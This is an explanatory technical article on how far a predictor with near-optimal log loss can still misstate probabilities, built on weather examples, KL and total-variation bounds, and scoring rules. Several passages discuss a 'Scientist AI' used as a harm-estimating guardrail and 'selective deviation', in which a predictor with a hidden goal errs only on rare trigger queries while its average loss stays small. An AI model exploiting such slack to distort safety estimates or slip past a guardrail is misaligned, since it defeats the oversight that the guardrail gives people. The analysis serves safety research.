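# How far a predictor with near-optimal training loss can still deviate in its answers

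## What does it mean for a predictor to be almost optimal?

A predictor is a system that takes a query and returns probabilities for the possible answers. Examples include a weather service that announces a 70 percent chance of rain and a language model, which takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers commonly train predictors with log loss, a score whose best possible average is achieved by reporting the correct probabilities. Some arguments for the safety of advanced AI rely on this property, because if only one predictor is optimal, a system at the optimum cannot vary its answers to serve a hidden goal. In practice, training ends with a loss slightly above the optimum, and predictors with the same slightly imperfect loss can give different answers.

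### Ten days of weather

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer, averaged over queries. If a forecaster announces an 80 percent chance of rain, the loss for that day is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if it rains, and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if it stays dry. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero when the predictor is fully confident in the right answer and infinite when it is fully confident in a wrong one.

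Now take ten days. On five mornings the barometer is falling, and rain then has an 80 percent chance. On the other five it is steady, and rain has a 20 percent chance. To keep the arithmetic clean, suppose the weather matches these chances exactly, with rain on four of the first five days and on one of the others. Three forecasters compete:

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given when falling | Chance of rain given when steady | Average log loss (nats) | Excess over A |
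|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0.546 | 0.046 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |

Forecaster A reports the correct chances and still loses half a nat a day. Skill can't remove this irreducible loss, because the barometer reading leaves some uncertainty about the weather. The irreducible loss differs from place to place, which is why Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against comparing scores across different sets of situations. A forecaster in a desert town, for example, will have a low loss even without skill. The excess loss, ε, is a forecaster's loss minus the irreducible loss.

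### Excess loss is an average divergence

Write π(x) for the query distribution, meaning how often each query x occurs (here one half for each barometer reading). Write P(y|x) for the correct probability of answer y, and Q(y|x) for the probability that the predictor reports. The expected log loss is

L(Q) = Σₓ π(x) Σ_y P(y|x) · [−ln Q(y|x)]

Since −ln Q equals −ln P + ln(P/Q), the sum splits into two parts:

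L(Q) = Σₓ π(x) Σ_y P(y|x) · [−ln P(y|x)] + Σₓ π(x) Σ_y P(y|x) · ln[P(y|x)/Q(y|x)]

The first part is the irreducible loss, which does not depend on Q. In the second part, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for query x, KL(P‖Q), which is the extra log loss from reporting Q when P is correct. So ε is the average of KL(P‖Q) over the query distribution. For Forecaster B, the divergence is zero on falling-barometer days and 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.092 nats, on steady days. Half of all days are steady, so ε is about 0.046. The order of the two distributions matters. If the correct probability had been 40 percent and B had said 20, the divergence would have been about 0.105 nats.

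KL divergence is never negative because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. With t = Q/P, this means that the sum of P · ln(Q/P), which is the negative of the divergence, is at most the sum of Q − P. That sum cannot exceed zero when both sets of probabilities add up to one. Equality requires Q = P for every answer. An average of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term with positive weight is zero, so a predictor with ε = 0 gives the correct probabilities on every query that has positive weight. The optimum is therefore unique on those queries, but log loss does not constrain the predictor on queries with weight zero.

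Statisticians call a score strictly proper if it has a unique best forecast, an idea Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to 1952. The aim was to get human forecasters to be honest. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who believes an event has an 80 percent chance expects a worse score from announcing any other number. Not every sensible-looking score has this property. Meteorologists often rescale scores against a reference forecast, and the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

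The same identity holds for language models, with the text so far as the query and the next word as the answer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) uses it to define a near-optimal model as one whose KL divergence per word is at most ε. But a measured loss is a single number, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that one can't tell from a model's loss on a word how much of it is excess. Estimating ε is therefore a separate problem.

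### Why a unique optimum matters for safety

A research program led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio relies on the optimum being unique. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail. The system estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and a rule blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold. A distorted estimate could let a dangerous action through.

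Bengio and colleagues argue that each query must have only one valid probability, because a hidden process could choose among several equally correct answers and so influence events. For example, if predicting a bank run can start one, a high probability and a low probability may both prove accurate, and a system scored only on accuracy could report either. Their remedy is to ask about a hypothetical world in which the forecast has no effect. A query can also lack a single answer when it assumes something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio, which becomes zero divided by zero under an impossible assumption, so any answer fits. The 2025 proposal is to detect and reject such queries.

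The only valid answer to each query is its Bayesian posterior probability. The prior gives every candidate theory of the world a starting weight, which is larger for simpler theories. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory assigned to the observed data, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The posterior probability is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted this way.

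The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, which is developing the system, gives 0.05 as a sample output in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Requirement 3.34 of *Safety from Honesty* calls for a training objective that equals zero at the posterior and is positive for every other predictor. Excess log loss measured against the posterior would satisfy this requirement, provided that every query has positive weight, though the requirement does not prescribe log loss.

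That proviso is easy to meet in theory, but it guarantees little about the answer to any one query. Under Requirement 5.17 of the same paper, the objective is a weighted average of the losses on individual queries, with a guaranteed minimum share of the weight for safety-relevant queries as a group. There are so many possible queries that almost all of them must have tiny weights. This makes no difference at exactly zero loss, since even the rarest query must be answered correctly, but it matters a great deal when the loss is slightly above zero. An error adds to the loss only its divergence multiplied by the weight of its query.

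In the weather example, ε was the distance from the true chance of rain. For the Scientist AI, it is the distance from the posterior, which can itself be wrong where data are thin or the prior is bad. A predictor with ε = 0 in this sense matches the posterior but can still be wrong about the world. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind from their safety claim.

### Why training stops short

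Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe training as a path from one harmless point, a randomly initialized network too incoherent to have goals, to another, the ideal, disinterested predictor. The difficulty, they write, is ensuring that the optimization process does not pick up goals along the way. Every predictor that people deploy will be somewhere along that path.

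*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons why training does not produce an optimal predictor. A network of finite size cannot represent the ideal predictor exactly. It also learns from a finite and often biased sample of the situations it will encounter. And the training algorithm halts before it finds even the best fit to that sample, often because developers stop it early on purpose. Each shortfall adds a nonnegative amount to the loss, and in practice all three amounts are above zero. Scaling up reduces their total but does not eliminate it. In the model of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), one part of the reducible error falls as a power of the number of parameters and another as a power of the amount of data, and neither part reaches zero at any finite size.

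The Scientist AI would avoid part of this problem. The prior and a fixed dataset fully determine its posterior, so developers can generate as many training queries as their compute allows, and only compute limits accuracy. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that finite compute leaves "room for unexpected behavior", which they hope to contain with confidence intervals and guardrails. One of their examples suggests that the remaining error may be spread unevenly. A network that searches for good theories can miss one entirely, much as a climber with only an altimeter can miss a whole mountain. Such an omission would seriously harm only the minority of answers that depend on the missing theory.

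Bengio and colleagues (2026) show that, in the limit of unlimited compute, the guarded system is as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. When training stops earlier, they need a separate theorem about how rare dangerous predictors are among those with similar loss.

### Training loss, fresh data and use

Read literally, "near-optimal training loss" refers to the average loss on the examples the predictor learned from, which can mislead. A forecaster who memorized the ten days above could predict each with certainty and score zero, half a nat below the irreducible loss, and then do terribly on the eleventh. The decomposition into irreducible and excess loss concerns expected loss, which developers estimate with fresh examples drawn in the same way as the training data. No predictor can have an expected loss below the irreducible loss, so a small ε means that the predictor's expected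 loss is close to the best possible.

Loss in use can differ from training loss because users may ask a different mix of questions. Forecaster B has an excess loss of 0.046 nats over the ten days. With the same forecasting rule, its excess loss doubles to 0.092 in a dry season with only steady-barometer mornings and drops to zero in a season of falling barometers. If no query is more than k times as common in use as in training, the excess loss in use is at most k times the excess loss in training. No such k exists if users ask a query that training never includes.

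Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the queries that arise in deployment (Assumption 4.13). Even under this assumption, the guarantee covers the distribution of queries as a whole, and they note that any fixed predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

### How far an answer moves

KL divergence measures the extra loss from an error, in nats. Someone who acts on a forecast wants to know how wrong the probabilities are, and the natural measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. On steady-barometer days B gives 40 percent where 20 is correct, so the distance is 0.2. With more than two answers, the event can combine several. If the correct chances of rain, snow and dry weather are 50, 20 and 30 percent, and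 a forecaster gives 40, 10 and 50, the distance is again 0.2, because the forecast for "rain or snow" is 50 percent instead of 70. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike KL divergence, is the same in both directions.

A predictor can have a low average excess loss and still be far off on rare inputs. For example, suppose a forecaster gives the correct chance of rain every day except the day of the harbor festival, which comes once in a thousand days. The correct chance that day is 80 percent, and the forecaster says 20. This forecast is off by 60 percentage points and adds 0.83 nats of expected loss that day, but the average excess loss over all days is only 0.0008 nats. A second forecaster, who moves every forecast about 1.7 percentage points toward 50 percent, has the same average excess loss, so the average can't show which forecaster will be far off on the festival day.

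The first forecaster answers correctly almost everywhere but wrongly on a chosen set of queries, a pattern called selective deviation. The feature that sets off the wrong answers, here the festival, is called the trigger. Either a gap in the data or a hidden goal could produce this pattern, and we cannot tell which from ε alone. If a predictor's excess loss is small but not zero, how far off can a single answer be? Can the error concentrate on the rare queries that matter most? Could a system with goals exploit that error?

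## How far can one answer's probabilities move for a given excess loss?

For a single query, Pinsker's inequality sets the limit:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

TV is the total variation distance between the correct probabilities P and the reported probabilities Q, and KL(P‖Q) is the excess loss on that one query, in nats. If the excess loss is 0.01 nats, TV is at most 0.071, so no event's probability can be off by more than about 7 percentage points. If it is 0.0001 nats, TV is at most 0.0071. The limit depends on the excess loss for that query, not on the average over queries.

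For Forecaster B's divergence of 0.092 nats on steady-barometer days, Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of 0.214, and B's actual shift was 0.2.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, link total variation (TV) to a guessing game. A fair coin toss decides whether an outcome is drawn from P or from Q, and a player who sees only the outcome guesses which. The best strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. When TV is 0.071, that probability is 53.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing blind.

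The inequality's name is a bit of a misattribution, according to *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012). Pinsker had a weaker version, and Csiszár and Kullback obtained the explicit form in 1967.

### The proof for two outcomes

Suppose that the only outcomes are rain and no rain, with correct probability p and reported probability q for rain. The KL divergence then has just two terms, and it is common to write it with small letters:

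kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The total variation distance is |p − q|, so Pinsker's inequality amounts to kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². The proof in Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, and in Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook uses one integral. Imagine a report x that starts at the correct value p, where the divergence is zero, and slides up to q. (If q is below p, swap rain and no rain.) The derivative of kl(p‖x) with respect to x is

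(x − p) / (x(1 − x))

The product x(1 − x) is never larger than 1/4, its value at even odds, so the derivative is at least 4(x − p). Integrating from p to q gives

kl(p‖q) ≥ ∫ 4(x − p) dx = 2(q − p)²

The square root also follows from the derivative, which is zero at the correct probability and grows as the report moves away, so small errors add very little loss. If the correct probability is 50 percent, moving the report from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.0002 nats to the expected loss, while moving it from 56 to 57 percent adds 0.0026, about 13 times as much.

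The limit on how far an answer's probabilities can shift falls slowly as excess loss falls, which makes it hard for a developer to guarantee a particular answer. Halving the divergence lowers the limit by only 29 percent, and lowering the limit tenfold requires a hundredfold cut in excess loss. Guaranteeing a shift of at most one percentage point requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats, and guaranteeing a tenth of a point requires at most 0.000002 nats.

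### More than two outcomes

The general case follows because merging outcomes never increases the divergence. In the earlier three-outcome forecast, the correct chances of rain, snow and dry weather are 50, 20 and 30 percent, and the forecaster says 40, 10 and 50. The divergence is 0.097 nats. Merging rain and snow into "precipitation", which has a correct chance of 70 percent and a reported chance of 50, lowers the divergence to 0.082 nats.

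The missing 0.015 nats came from the split between rain and snow. On days with precipitation, the correct chance of rain is 5/7 and the forecaster's is 4/5. The divergence between those conditional forecasts is 0.021 nats, but it counts only on the 70 percent of days with precipitation. In general, the full divergence equals the merged divergence plus an average of the divergences inside the merged groups. Because those divergences are never negative, merging outcomes never increases the divergence.

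This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) describe it in *Fano's inequality for random variables* as the principle that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

To finish the proof, we take the event whose probability differs most between P and Q, and group the outcomes into those inside the event and those outside it. The total variation distance stays the same, because it equals the difference in this event's probability. Grouping also cannot increase the divergence, so the two-outcome inequality gives the result. In the weather example, the divergence is 0.097 before grouping and 0.082 after, and the lower bound is 2 · 0.2² = 0.08.

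The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers, so it is the same for a rain forecast as for a language model that spreads its probability over tens of thousands of word fragments. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also extend the reduction from events to any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of a harvest lost to frost. If the expected share is 30 percent under P and 40 percent under Q, the divergence between them must be at least kl(0.3‖0.4), or about 0.022 nats.

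### Sharper limits for a named event

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact at even odds. Reporting 0.57 when the true probability is 0.50 adds about 0.0099 nats of excess loss, and for that excess the inequality limits the shift to 0.0703, just above the actual 0.07. Canonne uses forecasts of this kind to show that the inequality's constant can't be improved, because the ratio of the divergence to the squared distance tends to 2 as the report approaches 0.50.

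The inequality is loose near 0 and 1 because the proof replaces x(1 − x) with 1/4. At x = 0.01 the product is about 0.01, so the true derivative is 25 times as large as the one in the proof.

A better method for a particular event is to use the two-outcome divergence directly instead of Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence for the whole answer is at most ε, then by data processing kl(p‖q) ≤ ε for the event, and solving this inequality gives the possible probabilities. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that no formula gives the solution, but a computer can find it numerically, and the result is always at least as tight as Pinsker's. The search is easy because kl(p‖q) rises as p and q move apart.

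With a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, the limits are as follows:

| Probability of the event | Possible reports, if this is the correct probability | Possible correct probabilities, if this is the report | Range from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.0% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| 10% | 6.3% to 14.8% | 6.0% to 14.5% | 2.9% to 17.1% |
| 1% | 0.16% to 3.1% | almost 0% to 2.7% | 0% to 8.1% |

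The two middle columns differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. People who use a predictor see the reported probability, not the correct one, so they need the third column. If a guardrail's predictor reports a 1 percent chance of harm, and its divergence on that query is at most 0.01 nats, the correct chance is at most 2.7 percent. Pinsker's inequality alone would guarantee only that it is at most 8.1 percent. In percentage points, the exact limits are much narrower at 1 percent than at 50 percent, but the correct chance can still be nearly three times the reported one, and log loss penalizes such errors about rare events quite lightly.

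There is also a formula that comes closer than Pinsker's without a computer search. Ordentlich and Weinberger published it in 2005, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof. For an event with reported probability q,

|p − q| ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / φ(q)), where φ(q) = ln((1 − q)/q) / (1 − 2q)

At even odds, φ is 2 (as a limit, since the fraction is 0/0 there), and the formula is the same as Pinsker's. As q approaches 0 or 1, φ grows without limit. At q = 0.01, φ is about 4.7, which allows a shift of 4.6 percentage points for an excess loss of 0.01 nats. For the same loss, Pinsker's inequality allows 7.1 points, and the numerical solution is 1.7 points.

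The formula is exact when the correct probability is 1 − q, as it was on the day of the harbor festival, when the forecaster said 20 percent and 80 was correct. The divergence was 0.83 nats, for which the formula allows a shift of exactly 0.6 and Pinsker's inequality allows 0.64. So when the forecaster reports 20 percent, no other correct probability gives a larger squared shift per nat of divergence.

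### When the divergence is large

At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of √(2/2) = 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no useful bound at 2 nats or above. Divergences this large are not unusual on a single query. If rain has an 80 percent chance and a forecaster says 1 percent, the divergence is 3.2 nats.

Bretagnolle and Huber published a bound in 1978 that still works in this range:

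TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q)))

The right-hand side is below 1 for every finite divergence. For the forecaster who said 1 percent, it is 0.98, while the actual shift is 0.79. The limit is weak, but it rules out an answer that puts all its probability on outcomes that cannot happen. Pinsker's inequality cannot rule out such an answer once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

One proof in Canonne's note starts with the smaller of each outcome's two probabilities under P and Q. These add up to 1 − TV, and the larger ones add up to 1 + TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ √(P · Q))², because the smaller probability times the larger one is P times Q. The sum Σ √(P · Q) is the average of √(Q/P) when outcomes follow P. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least the average of log √(Q/P), which is −KL/2. So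 Σ √(P · Q) is at least exp(−KL/2), and its square is at least exp(−KL). Hence 1 − TV² ≥ exp(−KL), which rearranges to the bound.

For small divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is weaker than Pinsker's, though Canonne shows it is never more than a factor of √2 worse. The two bounds cross at a divergence of about 1.6 nats, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024).

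Neither is the best possible. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker’s Bound*, looks for the largest total variation distance that a given divergence permits. Merging outcomes again reduces the problem to two of them, and what remains is a minimization over one variable, which does not simplify to a formula but is easy to do by computer. Polyanskiy and Wu give the same limit as a curve traced by a parameter. The last column of this table follows from that curve:

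| Divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.997 | 0.993 |

For a well-trained predictor the top rows matter most, and there Pinsker's simple formula is almost as tight as possible. At small divergences, probabilities can move almost as far as the formula allows, at least for events near even odds, so a better theorem of the same kind would not help much. Narrowing the limit further requires a smaller divergence or some knowledge about the event, such as that it is rare.

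### Why no converse holds

A small divergence guarantees a small shift, but the converse is false. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and a predictor assigns it probability zero. The total variation distance is 0.000001, but the divergence is infinite because the predictor has a one-in-a-million chance of infinite loss, which makes its expected loss infinite.

*Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) states that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while the divergence between them is arbitrarily large. A high excess loss can therefore come from a large error in the probabilities, or from a tiny one in which the predictor assigned zero probability to something that could happen, so it is not evidence that the probabilities have moved far.

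The order of the distributions matters here too. Polyanskiy and Wu compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands heads. If the coin is fair and the predictor is certain of heads, the divergence is infinite, because a single tail disproves the forecast. If the coin always lands heads and the predictor says 50 percent, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because no run of heads can rule out a fair coin. The total variation distance is 0.5 in both cases.

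A converse does hold if the predictor never gives any outcome a probability below some floor. Write Q_min for the smallest probability that it reports. With finitely many outcomes, Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook gives

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1 + 2 · TV² / Q_min)

With a probability floor of 0.001, a shift of 0.01 adds at most 0.18 nats of excess loss. Lowering the floor to 0.000001 raises that limit to 5.3 nats, and the limit grows without bound as the floor approaches zero.

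## Which distortions does log loss punish, and which does it barely notice?

Most errors in probabilities near zero add little to log loss, although the loss is infinite when a predictor rules out something that then happens. The table shows how much each of eight distortions adds to the loss on a single yes-or-no query. The log loss column is kl(p‖q), where p is the correct probability and q is the reported one. The last column shows the increase under the Brier score, the average squared error of the reported probability.

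| Distortion | Correct | Reported | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying a certainty | 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Denying an even chance | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 6.2 | 0.25 |
| Giving an impossibility even odds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Understating a risk a hundredfold | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.000098 |
| Understating a rarer risk a millionfold | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0.013 | 0.000001 |
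| Overstating a risk a hundredfold | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.000098 |
| Giving an impossibility a small chance | 0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Ruling out a real risk | 0.01 | 0 | infinite | 0.0001 |

To get the expected excess log loss, we multiply each outcome's correct probability by the log ratio of its correct to its predicted probability, then add up the results. A huge error about a rare outcome therefore adds little. Suppose a river has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year and a forecaster says 0.01 percent. In a flood year the forecaster loses 9.2 nats, where a correct forecast would have lost 4.6. In a dry year the forecaster does better than the correct forecast by about 0.01 nats. The average excess loss is 0.046 − 0.010, or 0.036 nats, about the same as from giving a fair coin a 37 percent chance of heads.

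Understating a risk p by a further factor of ten adds only p · ln 10 to the expected loss, which is 0.023 nats for a 1 percent risk and 0.0023 nats for a risk of one in a thousand. So the rarer the event, the further a predictor can understate its risk for the same excess loss. With 0.01 nats of excess loss, a predictor can report a 1 percent risk as low as 0.16 percent, as the previous section's table showed. It can report a risk of one in a thousand as low as about one in 60 million, and a risk of one in ten thousand as low as a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

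These penalties are expected values, so they may not show up in a particular test. If 1,000 queries each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk, there is a 37 percent chance that the event never happens. In that case, the predictor that assigned it a probability of one in a billion scores better than the one that gave the correct probability.

### Adding probability to false answers

Now suppose that the truth excludes some answers to a query, and a predictor moves a share δ of its probability onto them, shrinking all the others in proportion. Every answer that can occur now has 1 − δ times its correct probability, so the loss rises by −ln(1 − δ) whichever of them occurs. Setting this equal to the excess loss ε gives

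δ = 1 − exp(−ε)

No other arrangement puts more probability on false answers for the same excess loss. Merging the answers into two groups, "possible" and "excluded" (false), leaves a divergence of −ln(1 − δ), where δ is the total probability the predictor gives to excluded answers. Merging never increases the divergence, so the excess loss is at least −ln(1 − δ). An excess loss of 0.01 nats therefore allows just under 1 percent probability on false answers.

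Log loss does not depend on how a predictor divides probability among the false answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper scores determined entirely by the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Log loss therefore penalizes a 1 percent chance of a misspelled word exactly as much as a 1 percent chance of a dangerous instruction, when both are wrong.

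Log loss penalizes a predictor far more for nearly ruling out something that can happen than for giving probability to something that can't. Giving even odds to something impossible adds 0.69 nats to the expected loss, while giving odds of one in a million to something with an even chance adds 6.2. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe log loss as a measure of coverage, because a low loss requires some probability on everything that people might write. Developers often exclude the least likely words when they generate text. This improves the text's quality but raises the log loss, because it also excludes rare words that people do use.

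A 1 percent share on false answers matters more if a system samples its answers, choosing each one at random according to the predictor's probabilities. In n independent samples, the chance of at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which equals 1 − exp(−nε) when δ is at its limit. For 1,000 samples:

| Excess loss (nats) | Largest share on false answers | Expected false answers in 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
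|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% | 9.95 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | 0.09995% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this kind of accumulation. They gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. A model can therefore look safe on one answer per request and still have a small probability of harm on most requests. These figures don't measure excess loss, since safety training has aims other than matching a known distribution.

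### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the average of (q − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the excess is (p − q)². Like log loss, the Brier score is strictly proper. The two scores have different units, so the two columns of the first table can be compared only in their proportions.

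The Brier score gives even less weight than log loss to errors about rare risks. Log loss penalizes denying a certainty about 380 times as much as understating a 1 percent risk a hundredfold, while the Brier score penalizes it about 10,000 times as much. Reporting zero for a real 1 percent risk adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

For any event less likely than not, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast that is more than twice the correct probability. If an event has a 10 percent chance, a forecast of zero has an excess Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 25 percent has 0.0225. Under log loss, the excess is infinite for the forecast of zero and 0.07 nats for the 25 percent forecast. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers the Brier score's ranking a reason to abandon it. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake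 forecasts using proper scoring rules*, work through the consequences for a probability of one in a thousand, close to an estimate for a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster.

Jewson argues from intuition and assumes that nobody knows in advance which decisions will depend on the forecast. Serafini and colleagues prefer to match the score to the task. For earthquake alarms they lean toward log loss, since an overconfident forecast could lead to deaths, but they point out that a few observations can dominate log loss because it is unbounded.

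Log loss and the Brier score differ in how sensitive they are to errors at different probabilities. For a small error, the expected penalty is about half the squared error times the score's sensitivity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives this sensitivity as 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for log loss. Log loss is therefore far more sensitive near 0 and 1 than at even odds.

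Despite that extra sensitivity, log loss doesn't always penalize understating a rare risk more than overstating it. Understating does add more loss when the two errors are equal in percentage points. If the correct probability is 1 percent, reporting 0.1 percent adds 0.014 nats to the expected loss, while reporting 1.9 percent adds 0.0026. But people usually compare small risks by ratio, and when the errors are equal in ratio, overstating adds more. If the correct probability is 0.01 percent, reporting a hundred times too much adds 0.0095 nats, while reporting a hundred times too little adds only 0.00036.

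*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) builds a family of scores that let evaluators choose how heavily to penalize understating a probability relative to overstating it. The weight on errors near a probability t is roughly t raised to the power −α, and setting α to 0 gives squared error. These scores penalize understating by a given factor more than overstating by the same factor when α is above 1.5, and less when α is below 1.5. Near zero, log loss behaves like α = 1, so it penalizes understating less. Adding a small shift to t keeps the penalty finite even for an estimate of exactly zero.

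The choice of score can decide which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways to estimate how often a small language model would choose a given word, for words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A new method they introduced often beat the strongest existing one when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the existing method could win because it tended to overestimate.

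### Clipping and label smoothing

The largest penalties cause a practical problem, because one bad forecast can outweigh all the others. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares two teams by 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. If one team gives an event a 0.1 percent chance, the other gives it 10 percent, and it happens, the first team loses 460 points on that question. In its early 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared professional forecasters with AI systems on 99 questions, and the professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question. A single 460-point loss would have moved that average by 4.7 points.

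Clipping keeps reports between a minimum and a maximum, which limits the loss on any one question. Most of the winning AI forecasters do this, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). With a floor of 1 percent, the loss on one question can never exceed 4.6 nats. But the predictor then can't report any risk below 1 percent, and reporting 1 percent for something impossible adds 0.01 nats of loss each time.

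If developers clip probabilities at a floor of 1 percent only when they compute the score, the predictor can still report one in a billion, but it gets the score for 1 percent. All reports below the floor then get the same score, so the optimum is no longer unique in the range where rare risks lie.

Label smoothing changes the training target instead. The usual target gives probability 1 to the correct answer. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform distribution over all K possible answers, giving the uniform distribution weight β, so the correct answer gets 1 − β + β/K and every other answer gets β/K. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that smoothing made fine-tuned language models less overconfident on a multiple-choice exam with almost no change in accuracy, though it helped much less in smaller models.

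Smoothing hardly reduces the largest penalty. For a yes-or-no query with β = 0.1, assigning a one-in-a-million chance to an event that is certain still raises the loss 12.9 nats above the new minimum. Smoothing has a much larger effect on the penalty for understating rare risks. Reporting one in a billion for a risk of one in a thousand now adds 0.85 nats instead of 0.013, because smoothing raises the target for that risk to 5.1 percent.

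But the best predictor under this objective also reports 5.1 percent, which is about 50 times too high. For a language model with 100,000 possible next words, only one of them correct, the same β puts almost 10 percent of the target on wrong words. A predictor that matches this target perfectly has an excess loss of 0.105 nats measured against the truth. Smoothing thus heavily penalizes understating a rare risk, but the correct probabilities are no longer optimal, as the safety arguments require them to be.

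### How language models misstate rare events

Nobody knows the correct probability of a rare sentence in ordinary text, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used the output of one language model as an artificial language in which they could compute the probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

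The new models underestimated the probability of the test sentences on average, as any imperfect model must, because the average shortfall in log probability is the KL divergence, which can't be negative. The underestimation was worse for rarer sentences, and the missing probability had gone to garbled ones, which the researchers made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing words. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement leveled off. The models were small by current standards, but they made the two errors that log loss penalizes lightly, understating rare truths and adding probability to falsehoods.

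Forecasts of real events show a similar gap. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models about 300 prediction-market questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability below 10 percent on 36 of them. Its forecasts for these averaged 5.4 percent, but seven of the events (19.4 percent) happened. If each event had a 5.4 percent chance and the events were independent, the probability of seven or more happening would be about 0.3 percent. An error of this size adds about 0.12 nats per question, much more than the distortions in the table that barely raise log loss. The sample is small, though, and the results for some other models are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 gave only one number below 50 percent, although 60 percent of the questions resolved to "no", which suggests that it often reported confidence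 in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes".

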